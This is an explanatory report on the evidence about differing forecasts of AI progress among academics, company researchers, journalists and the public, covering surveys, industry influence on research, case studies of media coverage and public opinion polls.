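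The changes do not show that private information caused the original disagreement, because company researchers probably learned something from ChatGPT's success too. Separating the two effects would require asking company staff and academics the same questions before and after a release.

### Who has forecast better?

Outside experts have repeatedly underestimated benchmark scores. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives an example from LEAP's survey of November and December 2025. The median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. According to a note below the post, the score meant solving five of 15 problems, so a few lucky answers would change it substantially.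 But the Institute had already found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three older benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

Something similar happened with time horizons in spring 2026. At the start of that LEAP survey, the best model could complete software tasks that take a skilled person 1.5 hours, succeeding 80% of the time. The median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed.

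Mathematics may be another case. In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. A quarter of experts put the chance below 30%. In November 2026 Alpöge, working with Claude, produced a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven. This counts against the experts who thought such a result unlikely, but it doesn't prove that 60% was too low, since an event with that probability can happen early.

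Researchers have also sometimes been too optimistic, or at least more optimistic than those surveyed later. Researchers in later surveys expected 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts asked about in 2016 to take longer than the 2016 respondents had thought.

Company leaders have also made bad forecasts. In December 2024, Elon Musk wrote that AI was increasingly likely to surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. Months after that date, Mythos Preview was still failing about one in five software tasks that take a skilled person three hours. Other predictions remain open or are difficult to test. Amodei's forecast for "2026 or 2027" could still come true until the end of 2027, and his statement that AGI "could come as early as 2026" would not be wrong even if AGI came in 2035.

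This evidence doesn't show whether company insiders forecast better than academics. Experts underestimated AI progress, but a company leader can correctly expect faster progress than they did and still be badly wrong about the date. A fair comparison would score company staff and academics on the same questions. LEAP's organisers plan to compare the accuracy of different expert groups, although 20 people from five companies are too few to reveal small differences clearly.

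### Experience with different models

Academics may expect slower progress than company researchers because they have worked with weaker models. This is plausible given the lag between a model's release and its evaluation in academic papers. Someone whose last serious project used GPT-4o has seen less evidence of fast progress than a company engineer who works with a new model every few months.

Field and colleagues' interviews contain some hints that experience with AI tools may shape researchers' expectations. Participants described tools that made them several times more productive, and one company researcher described future progress as a faster version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. But university researchers can buy Claude Code too, so if experience were the main cause of the difference, academics who use it heavily should give forecasts close to those of company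 staff. Testing this would take a survey that records which models each respondent uses, and none of the results described here are broken down that way.

The surveys also go out of date. University College London surveyed its researchers before the first reasoning models came out. AI Impacts published the results of its December 2024 survey in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra was already on the market. Comparing those academics' answers with statements that company leaders made in 2026 would mix the effect of the date with any difference between the two groups.

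### Who chooses to work for an AI company?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on the future of AI at Cambridge, suggested to Barfield that the difference may come from career choices. A researcher who thinks current methods will soon produce very powerful AI has a good reason to join a company that is spending billions on them. One who expects those methods to reach a limit may prefer a university, where it is easier to work on something else. The two could keep disagreeing even if they read the same papers and used the same models.

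This is probably part of the explanation, but none of these studies followed researchers from before they took a job until afterwards, so we can't tell whether companies attract optimists or make people more optimistic. Interviewing former employees might help, since they keep much of what they learned but no longer have the same job, but Field and colleagues interviewed only four.

Pay, computing power and interesting colleagues also attract people to companies. Most new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada join companies, and they are unlikely to all be unusually optimistic about AGI. Self-selection could be much stronger at the few companies that say they are trying to build AGI.

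Field's survey suggests that a researcher's speciality matters more than whether they work at a company or a university. Safety researchers were much more inclined than either group to think that existing methods could produce AGI. They were also more familiar with ideas such as instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AIs with different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Seventy percent of academics had at most heard of the term. Reading about such ideas may have convinced the safety researchers, or people already worried about AGI may have been more likely to read about them.

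Academics who study AI are not a neutral comparison group either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. People who thought AI had little potential would probably have chosen another field. Where researchers studied also seems to matter. In three surveys, Grace and colleagues found that researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected AI to outperform people at every task significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America, a difference that access to secret models seems unlikely to explain.

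### Do investors' billions affect what companies predict?

Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield that companies had made big investments and "they have to pay off". A start-up founder similarly told Field and colleagues that the leading companies needed to raise another $20 billion every year and that this depended on managing investors' expectations. A company that told investors AGI was 40 years away would struggle to raise that much.

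Leaders may still believe what they say. Jacob Coxon worked on pre-training at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years and resigned in September 2026. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes his posts, in which he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said executives speak more mildly to the press than in private. He was discussing danger rather than forecasting AGI, but anyone who fears such a catastrophe by 2030 must expect very fast progress.

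If this one person's account is accurate, at least some executives are not simply exaggerating to attract money. Financial interests could still affect what they sincerely believe, because people tend to find an argument more convincing when they would benefit if it were true. Researchers who own shares in their employer could have the same bias. A survey could look for it by comparing their forecasts with those of colleagues who own no shares.

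Money can also influence published research without anyone lying. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this happens. A company can publish favourable results and hold back unfavourable ones. It can also fund academics whose honest work already suits it, which helps them publish more and reach senior positions, while their critics go without that funding. This gives the industry more influence over the field, even if it never asks researchers to change what they write.

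A company can also choose methods that make one kind of result more likely. In a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being, Meta's researchers accepted results with a p-value below 0.1. (The p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect.) Studies of the platform's possible harms during the 2020 US election, on which Meta collaborated, used a stricter standard. One found 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump among people who had left the platform. The p-value was 0.015, but it rose to 0.076 after a correction for the number of effects tested, so the researchers did not count the result as significant. The correction is good practice, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues object that Meta's research on benefits got an easier test.

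They also cite four Meta employees who gave the US Congress internal documents about children's safety in virtual reality. The employees alleged that the company had deleted evidence of harm from its research. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

This evidence is mostly about social media, and it concerns harm rather than the speed of progress. AI companies have a similar reason to play down harm, but they also often gain from making their technology sound powerful. These incentives can make published research too reassuring about AI's effects and too optimistic about its abilities.

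Company money also reaches universities. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, large technology companies funded about 10% of the papers, and public or non-profit organisations about 51%. These shares are minimums, because authors do not always acknowledge their funding. By the study's measure, 12% of the company-funded papers were highly cited, against 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none.

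Gnewuch and Ruas did not check whether company-funded papers reached conclusions that favoured the companies. These papers may be cited more because the companies chose better projects or paid for more computing power. If the funding did influence academics' views, it would presumably bring them closer to the companies' views and so reduce the disagreement.

### What do academics gain from being sceptical?

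Academics also have career incentives. A professor who works on an alternative to large language models would benefit if funders came to believe that those models were reaching their limits. A critic of a famous product may attract more attention than a colleague who confirms that it works. Bak-Coleman and colleagues' argument about selection would apply here too. If a university department or foundation preferred critics of the industry, sceptics would do better there without changing anything they wrote.

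Predicting AGI too soon may also hurt an academic's standing. Field and colleagues note that AI has a reputation for failing to deliver on enormous promises. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Barfield that talk of superhuman AI provokes an "immune reaction" because it sounds like science fiction. He was describing how hard it is to explain the subject to politicians and the public, but a young academic could get the same reaction from a hiring committee. Predicting slow progress is safer, since few people lose their reputation for saying in 2020 that AGI was a long way off.

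However, some research funding rewards the opposite view. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supports work on the dangers of AI, helped pay for LEAP, and Field did his survey during a fellowship in AI safety. A researcher who wants a grant to study the risks of AGI has little reason to argue that AGI will never arrive.

None of the studies here measured how much sceptical findings help an academic's career. Gringras and Salahshoor found no sign that sceptics test weaker models, but journals could still favour sceptical results, or researchers could put less effort into drawing out a model's abilities.

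### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie noticed that people's trust in estimates of nuclear missile accuracy varied with their distance from the work of producing them. The engineers who made the estimates knew how many assumptions and imperfect tests went into them. People who were committed to the missiles but had not done this work, such as military officials, trusted the estimates most. Opponents of the missiles, and supporters of rival weapons, trusted them least. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the line starts high, falls to a low point that MacKenzie called the certainty trough, and then rises again.

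If AI follows the same pattern, the researchers who build and test models should be quite uncertain about them. Executives, investors and enthusiastic customers should be the most confident, and academics with no connection to the companies should have the most doubts.

The University College London researchers believe they have found something like the first half of this pattern. Tech Brew quotes them as writing that "distance lends enchantment" in AI, and that the researchers closest to the technology are more uncertain. They contrast these researchers with a few powerful people who dominate the public debate, some of whom lead AI companies. But they surveyed AI researchers in general, most of whom had presumably never helped build a leading model.

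Academics are also hard to place in MacKenzie's scheme. They invented many of the methods behind current AI, which makes them producers of knowledge, but they lack access to the companies' unreleased models. A professor's doubts about AGI could come from knowing how the methods fail or from not knowing what the newest models can do, and the certainty trough offers no way to determine which.

MacKenzie's theory is also about how certain people are, whereas most of the surveys measure what they expect. Someone can be very unsure when AGI will arrive and still think it will probably be soon. One researcher at a leading company described self-improving AI to Field and colleagues as an "event horizon" that he or she could not see beyond. This researcher confidently expected enormous change but was very uncertain about what it would bring. The finding that company researchers were less sceptical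 than academics in the interviews therefore doesn't by itself contradict the theory.

LEAP's forecasts would allow a better test of the certainty trough, because members often give a range as well as a single estimate. Murphy and colleagues found that the experts' own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the total variation in these forecasts, and disagreement between experts for the other 51%. If the certainty trough applies to AI, people who build leading models should give wider ranges than people in industry who only use them. To test this, the organisers would need to recruit many more of the builders.

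## How do papers and company announcements become news?

Few people read AI papers or system cards. Most hear about a new model or study from a news story, whose writer has decided which result to report and whom to ask about it. JRC (2025), a report by the European Commission's research service, covers 293,729 mainstream online articles on generative AI from January 2022 to July 2025. Other researchers have counted who gets quoted in smaller samples of articles.

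### Who gets quoted?

In *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), Brennen, Nielsen and Philip Howard examined eight months of AI coverage in six UK news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' announcements, initiatives and new products, from smartphones to sex robots. A third of the sources came from industry, nearly twice as many as from universities and six times as many as from government. Most of the industry sources were chief executives or other senior managers.

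This finding lost a detail almost immediately. The Reuters Institute's press release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, reports that a third of articles were based on industry sources. The institute's 2019 follow-up, *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, gives the figure as a third of unique sources. These are different claims, because an article can quote several people. The second is probably correct, since the original abstract also describes a share of sources.

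Later studies cover more countries, but each counted something different. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) recorded who put forward each interpretation of AI, such as the idea that it will boost the economy, and included journalists. *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?* (Lüders, Promies and colleagues) counted the people whom ten German newspapers quoted about ChatGPT and similar tools. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) looked at three months of the *New York Times*.

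CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* gives the newest figures, for 2025. CARMA sells media monitoring to companies and has published only a summary of its method. The trade publication Marketing-Interactive reports an additional CARMA figure, for academics.

| Study | Coverage | Sample | Industry | Academics or scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen and Nielsen | UK, published 2018 | Six outlets over eight months | 33% of unique sources | 17% |
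| Zai and colleagues | US, UK, Germany and Switzerland, November 2020 to November 2022 | 1,588 articles | 13.4% of interpretations | 11.5% |
| Lüders and colleagues | Germany, November 2022 to April 2024 | 905 articles, 1,247 appearances by quoted people | 30.1% of appearances | 29.8% |
| Barakat | *New York Times*, January to March 2024 | Number of articles not given | 67% of people quoted | Part of the other 33% |
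| CARMA | 37 markets, 2025 | 12,000 articles from 500 outlets | CEOs, 43% of leading commentators | 26% |

The percentages for business and scientists in Zai and colleagues' study are low because the study also counted journalists, who supplied 62.6% of the interpretations. Without journalists, business would account for about 36% of interpretations and scientists for about 31%, close to the German result. The two largest studies with published methods therefore found scientists nearly as prominent as business people, which does not fit the view that industry leads the debate. Barakat's result is consistent with that view, but her sample covers only one newspaper over three months.

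CARMA's 43% is hard to interpret. CARMA describes it as CEOs' share among the top groups of commentators, but Marketing-Interactive presents it as their share among those who promote AI's benefits. Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious* reports that CEOs appear in "more than one in ten articles". All three descriptions could fit the same data. The share of AI articles that quote a chief executive is probably far below 43%.

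Media attention also goes to very few companies. ChatGPT featured in 36% of the coverage in CARMA's sample and Claude in 4%. Sam Altman received a third of the coverage of AI leaders.

### How independent are the academics?

An academic source may also work for a company. For its 2019 follow-up, the Reuters Institute searched 114 major news outlets for the names of the 150 most-cited academic AI specialists in the UK and the 150 most-cited in the US. The 16% with company ties received 64.8% of the news mentions but only 18.3% of the academic citations. More than half of the 300 had no mentions.

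Companies have large press offices that can connect their researchers with reporters, which would explain part of the imbalance. They also hire academics who are already famous, so the fame may come before the company job. The data, which end in September 2019, cannot separate these two explanations.

Scientists who appear in the news also don't always talk about how well AI works. Lüders and colleagues sorted 730 of the news appearances they studied by the kind of expertise the person offered. About 41% involved people with practical experience of developing AI, mostly from companies. Another 25% offered ethical judgement, and only 20% offered research knowledge of how the technology works, its effects and its limits. Half of those who spoke about ethics were scientists. These figures are tentative because the two people who checked the coding did not agree closely enough on the categories.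 Still, a story can quote a professor without giving readers an independent opinion on whether a company's claim is true.

Barakat also noticed that the *New York Times* called people from technology companies "AI experts" but called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert".

### Does quoting companies make coverage favourable?

In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) analysed 208 articles published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* in the year to June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product discussed, 71% were mainly positive. The share was 46% among articles that also quoted someone without a stake, and 12% among those that quoted nobody with a stake.

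University researchers who described their own systems counted as having a stake, so the important difference was between people who had built the product and people who had not, rather than between companies and universities. The result also doesn't prove that sources change a story's tone. A reporter writing about a useful new product will naturally call its maker, while one writing about police surveillance may call an activist.

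Reporters can also be sceptical without help from outside sources. Of the *New York Times* articles that quoted only people with a stake, 38% still emphasised problems, usually because the journalist raised them. At the *Wall Street Journal* the share was 7%.

North American coverage is more negative than coverage elsewhere, but AI is probably not the main reason. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used two AI models to classify 8,924 articles about AI, published from January 2022 to September 2024 by 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They estimated that 33% of the North American articles were negative, compared with 13–15% in the other regions. They also classified 4,000 articles that were not mainly about AI, and the North American figure for those was higher, at 41%.

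CARMA rated 57% of worldwide AI coverage in 2025 as positive. The positive stories clustered around model launches, major conferences and large investments. This suggests that companies still influence when AI is in the news, but CARMA's summary doesn't give the share of stories that followed a launch. None of the newer studies updates the 60% that Brennen and Nielsen found.

### How do the details disappear?

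A result loses detail each time somebody passes it on. A paper may give the model's version, its settings and the kind of question it answered, but the abstract has room for only some of this, and a headline has room for almost none. In Gringras and Salahshoor's audit, abstracts mentioned the reasoning setting far less often than full texts did. About half of abstracts also draw conclusions about AI in general, so a reporter who writes that "AI" failed a test may be repeating the researchers accurately.

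A company's benchmark score depends on test conditions, such as the number of attempts and the harness, which is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions during the test. Readers also need to know whether the company ran the test itself. A headline may include only the model's name and a percentage.

These omissions tend to mislead in opposite directions. If a news story leaves out a paper's details, readers can mistake the failure of one older model for a failure of AI in general. They can also assume that any customer will get the result a company reports if the story omits that it came from the best available conditions.

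Copying makes the problem worse. Some journalists told the Reuters Institute that they reused quotes from press releases or other news articles. A reporter at a UK tabloid described this as "bridging the line with stealing". Anyone who relies on another outlet's article won't know what it left out without going back to the source.

Four well-known claims, two from researchers and two about OpenAI's models, show how this works. They are well known partly because people argued about them, so they aren't evidence of how often the news gets AI wrong.

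### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, researchers at Apple posted a preprint called "The Illusion of Thinking". Apple was not selling a leading reasoning model of its own, and the press treated the paper as research rather than as a company announcement. The researchers tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini on four kinds of puzzle that they could make gradually harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

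The reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on puzzles of medium difficulty, but both kinds failed completely on puzzles beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to reason less, although they could have continued for much longer.

The *Guardian* reported in a headline that advanced AI suffered "complete accuracy collapse" on complex problems. The phrase came from the abstract of Apple's paper, which used it for problems beyond a certain complexity. The headline did not mention that Apple had tested the models on puzzles, and it had no room to explain that Anthropic and OpenAI had already released stronger models than the ones tested.

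Alex Lawsen, who worked at Open Philanthropy, replied within days in a short paper that named Claude Opus as its first author. He made two main objections. The first was that the models didn't have enough tokens to write out their answers. A tower of 15 disks needs at least 32,767 moves. If each move takes about ten tokens, the full answer takes more than 300,000, and Apple's limit was 64,000. The second was that Apple had marked the models wrong for failing to solve river-crossing puzzles that have no solution. Pairs of people had to cross a river, which is impossible under the puzzle's rules with six or more pairs and a boat for three.

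The objection about space applies only to the largest towers. A ten-disk tower takes 1,023 moves, or roughly 10,000 tokens, which would easily fit, but the models were already failing at around that size. In July, researchers in Spain repeated both puzzles in "Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking". Once they removed the impossible versions of the river puzzle, the models solved cases with more than 100 pairs. The models still had trouble with towers of about eight disks.

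In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues reported solving a 20-disk tower, which takes more than a million moves, without error. They used many copies of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. Each copy worked on only one step, and the copies voted on the answer. The result is compatible with Apple's, which was for a model that writes out the whole solution alone, but it shows that a model's failure when working alone is a poor guide to what a system built around that model can do.

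Lawsen's reply spread widely online, but he later explained that he had written it partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes. The more careful work from July had a mixed result and no striking phrase, and it seems to have reached far fewer people. Someone who followed the argument through headlines and social media could easily have concluded, wrongly, either that AI cannot reason or that Apple's paper was worthless.

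### METR's developers

In METR's July 2025 trial, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most used the programming tool Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%). Afterwards, the programmers still believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

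METR put the main limits of the study in its title, "Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity". It also warned readers not to conclude that AI fails to speed up most programmers. Reuters kept some of these limits by writing "some experienced software developers" in its headline. The technology site *Ars Technica* applied the 19% slowdown to open-source developers generally in its headline. Neither headline gave the number of programmers studied or the age of the AI tools.

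The trial was sound, but its result went out of date. METR began a larger study in August 2025 and described the study's problems in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). New recruits took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more), and both intervals include no effect.

METR did not trust these numbers much either. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. AI may help most on those tasks, in which case leaving them out would make it look less useful than it is. METR concluded that AI probably sped up programmers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but could not give a reliable figure.

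The update came seven months after the original study and is much harder to put in a headline, because it reports two uncertain numbers and a problem with the method instead of one surprising number. People who want a figure therefore have a reason to keep citing the original 19%, even though METR no longer thinks it describes current tools.

### OpenAI's Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, keeps a website that lists more than 1,000 problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős and marks each as open or solved. In October 2025, Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, posted that he and a colleague had used GPT-5 to find solutions to ten problems "listed as open". When Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, repeated the claim, he called the ten problems "previously unsolved".

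Bloom explained that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers he had missed. Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing, and TechCrunch used the word in its headline.

The correction took only days and probably reached more people than the original claim. Bloom ran the list, so he could settle the question himself, and OpenAI's rivals were happy to spread his answer. Several news outlets covered the story only after the correction.

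However, anyone who remembered only the October 2025 correction would have underestimated what AI could do in mathematics three months later. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, produced a proof of Erdős problem 728, and a computer checked the proof in Lean. The mathematician Terence Tao judged that AI had solved the problem more or less on its own. Nobody had found the same result in earlier papers, although some contained similar results.

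The withdrawn claim also had more substance than the jokes about it suggested. Finding an old proof written in different terminology in an obscure journal is useful work, and it allowed Bloom to update his site.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small interactive puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit. People can solve all of the puzzles. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5%, and by July Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%.

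On 3 September, the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for the model on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with a second harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its working memory. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", which is true only of the higher score.

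Both numbers are correct, but 62.7% is the one to use when comparing Astra with other models. It was about twice Claude Opus 5's score of 30.16%. The 99.9% shows what Astra can do with OpenAI's own software, which may matter more to customers who will also have that software. Comparing 99.9% with Claude's score would credit the model with an improvement that came partly from the software.

The foundation made the two conditions clear on the first day, so reporters didn't need to wait for a correction. It also said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. Some coverage went further. The Spanish newspaper *Expansión* ran the headline "AGI has arrived", although its article also reported that the AI critic Gary Marcus disagreed. The Next Web, by contrast, explained in its headline that "OpenAI's AGI number" came from a harness rather than the model. Whether readers learned about the harness therefore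 depended on which article they saw.

### How can journalists check a claim?

In the Erdős and Astra cases, somebody outside OpenAI had the evidence and was willing to explain it. Reporters have no such person to ask when a company describes an internal test of an unreleased model. They can't repeat the test themselves, but they can name the company as the source, ask outside experts whether the claim is plausible, or look for employees who will talk, as Mills did at Anthropic and OpenAI.

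The evidence behind academic research is usually public, but reporters need to notice how old it is. In February 2026, Axios described an Oxford University study that found AI often gave people wrong health advice. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, pointed out that participants had used only GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. By then ChatGPT ran on GPT-5.2. Axios raised the same problem with a study of AI therapy that included GPT-3 and Claude 3 Haiku.

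Roose's check was quick and useful, and any reporter who opens the paper can do the same, but it doesn't settle whether the finding still holds. According to Axios, most of the wrong advice resulted from how people asked their questions, which a better model may or may not fix. Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, told Axios that a new system could invalidate a published result within a week. Even a careful article can get the dates wrong. Axios wrote that Llama 4 was released in 2024, but Meta released it in April 2025.

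The journalists who spoke to the Reuters Institute in 2019 talked more about time than about verification. One estimated receiving at least one email mentioning AI every day. Some regularly wrote stories from press releases, while others strongly denied doing so. Reporters at tabloids and online outlets had traffic targets to meet. Finding a new expert took time and might not produce a usable quote, so journalists returned to experts who had worked well before. One said that journalists, particularly in broadcasting, tend to stay too long with a source who has "a plausible manner and speaks well".

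These interviews took place before ChatGPT, and newsrooms have since had several years to learn about AI. None of the newer studies asked reporters how they check a benchmark score or what they do when a company won't share its data. The pressures the journalists described would make such checks less likely, because asking which evaluation harness a company used takes longer than copying the score.

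## What does the public believe about the pace of AI progress?

Pollsters rarely ask how fast people think AI is improving or what they think it can do. They more often ask whether people like AI, fear it or trust the companies that make it. Answers about hopes and fears are a poor substitute, because someone who expects very fast progress may look forward to it, dread it or not care.

### Does "too fast" describe the pace of progress?

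The AP-NORC research centre polled 2,140 US adults in late September 2026 (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Sixty-four percent said AI in the US was developing too quickly, roughly a quarter said the pace was about right, and 8% said it was too slow.

People who say AI is moving too fast are comparing its speed with the speed they want. Someone who thinks AI is improving slowly can still call it too fast if she thinks the government is even slower to regulate it. An engineer who expects superhuman AI within two years may say the pace is about right.

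The wording also seems to affect who says AI is moving too fast. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that people under 30 were more concerned than people 60 or older in the AP-NORC poll. Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) found the opposite among 1,005 registered voters in January, when those over 65 were more likely than those under 30 to say things were moving too fast. AP-NORC asked about the development of AI, while Fox asked about its use. Older people may worry more about how widely AI is being used, and younger people about what comes next, although opinion could also have changed between January and September.

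Other polls cover what people think should be done about AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 US adults in which most worried about AI models harming people on their own, and most also thought the US had to develop AI faster than China. Neither result measures how good respondents think AI is now.

Pew Research Center asked Americans whether AI was being made a bigger or smaller deal than it really is. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, gave the results to the podcast host Robert Wiblin in September 2025. Only 21% said bigger, 36% said smaller, and another 36% thought the descriptions were about right. Most Americans therefore did not dismiss AI as hype, but the question didn't measure what they thought AI could do.

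### When does the public expect powerful AI?

A few surveys have asked the public when they expect AI to bring about particular changes. For *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) invited a random sample of 4,046 Swedish adults to take part between June and October 2024, and 1,026 did. Of these respondents, 72% said AI would never lead to computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans, while about 13% expected it to within ten years. In contrast, 83% expected major medical breakthroughs from AI, and most of this group expected them within ten years.

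Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. About 34% of the Swedish respondents expected superintelligent machines beyond human control, but only 28% expected AI that could do every job. A machine could perhaps outwit humanity without being able to do every job, but many people probably answered each question separately, thinking of a film for one and their own workplace for the other.

In a 2023 survey of Americans reported in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), the median respondent expected the first AGI in two years, and both human-level AI and superintelligence in five. Since AGI usually means something close to human-level AI, the three-year difference suggests that many respondents did not know the term.

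These medians also leave out everyone who answered "never", which can change the result a lot. In Fors Connolly and colleagues' survey of Swedes, the median answer was that AI would never do all jobs as well as people. Without those who answered "never", the median would have been 11 to 15 years.

In a US survey from before ChatGPT, described in GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, the public predicted an earlier date for high-level machine intelligence than AI researchers did. The more recent LEAP surveys found the opposite pattern. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *A 50-Point Gap* reports that, across 68 of LEAP's forecasts, experts predicted much faster progress than the public did.

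Experts have moved their forecasts earlier since 2022, which could explain part of the reversal. The type of question has also changed. LEAP asks about specific benchmarks and products, which are harder to imagine from films than "machine intelligence".

### Eight-hour tasks: a worked example

In its LEAP survey, conducted between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median member of the public gave a 50% chance of this by 2037, the median expert by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028.

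The survey also asked how long a task AI would be able to complete, at the same success rate, by the end of 2026. The best model at the start of the survey could complete 1.5-hour tasks. The groups almost agreed in their answers. The table adds two calculations to the Institute's figures. The fourth column shows when AI would reach eight-hour tasks if task length kept doubling at the rate each group expected for the rest of 2026. The fifth shows how slowly task length would have to double after 2026 for AI to reach eight-hour tasks in the middle of the year each group gave.

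| Group | Forecast for end of 2026 | Forecast date for eight hours | Date if the 2026 rate continued | Doubling time needed after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | End of 2027 | About 7 years |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | September 2027 | About 3 years |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | September 2027 | About 15 months |

The public expected a doubling from 1.5 to 3 hours in a little over eight months. Going from 3 to 8 hours requires about 1.4 more doublings, which would take another year at the same rate. But the public's median date for reaching 8 hours is more than ten years after its date for 3 hours.

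All three groups therefore seem to expect progress to slow, and the public expects by far the sharpest slowdown. The calculation is rough because the medians come from separate questions, and there may be no respondent who gave both median answers.

People often underestimate growth that keeps doubling because they picture it as a straight line. This could explain some of the delay in the public's forecast, but not most of it. Even if AI added only 1.5 hours every eight months or so, it would reach eight hours in spring 2029, about eight years before the public expects.

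The design of the questions probably matters more. The record cannot fall below 1.5 hours, so even a sceptic who expects no progress by the end of 2026 has to answer 1.5. On the question about dates, the same sceptic can answer 2060 or 2090. Scepticism about AI can therefore shift the date forecasts much more than the 2026 forecasts.

Few people would know the current record without being told, so the public's short-term forecasts presumably relied on information that came with the question. If so, the near-agreement shows that people can make a sensible forecast from a recent figure, but not that they knew how good AI was before the survey.

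To predict a date further away, people have to rely on a general idea of how technology develops, and "about ten years" is a natural answer for something that sounds big but not impossible. Eight hours is also a working day, so some people may have imagined AI replacing a programmer rather than passing a test. Replacing a programmer would take more than a benchmark score, and 2037 would be a less surprising prediction for that.

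Claude Mythos Preview's 3.1-hour time horizon exceeded the public's short-term forecast before the survey closed. If time horizons kept doubling about every four months, a model would reach eight hours within about six months. Progress could slow, but it would have to slow drastically for models to take until 2037 to reach eight hours.

### Why are experts so much more optimistic?

The best-known gaps between experts and the public are about whether AI will do good. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East gives these figures from Stanford's 2026 AI Index for the US:

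| AI will have a positive effect on | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| How people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| The economy | 69% | 21% |
| School education | 61% | 24% |
| Medical care | 84% | 44% |

The figures are older than the report they appear in. Loakman and Lin (2026) note in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* that the data come from Pew's 2024 surveys of more than 5,000 US adults and 1,000 AI experts. The 50-point gap on jobs therefore reflects opinion before reasoning models were widely available.

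Experts and the public can agree about what AI can do but disagree about whether it is good for workers. The Los Angeles Times article quotes Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, who pictures driverless trucks running day and night on the motorway near his home. He is worried because he expects AI to become very capable. An AI researcher may expect the same trucks but think of cheaper deliveries, perhaps because the researcher's own job is not under immediate threat.

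Pew found that 64% of the public thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next few decades, compared with 39% of experts. Here too, the public could be more pessimistic because it thinks AI is more capable or because it expects employers to use it differently. No one can check these forecasts yet because the decades they cover have barely begun.

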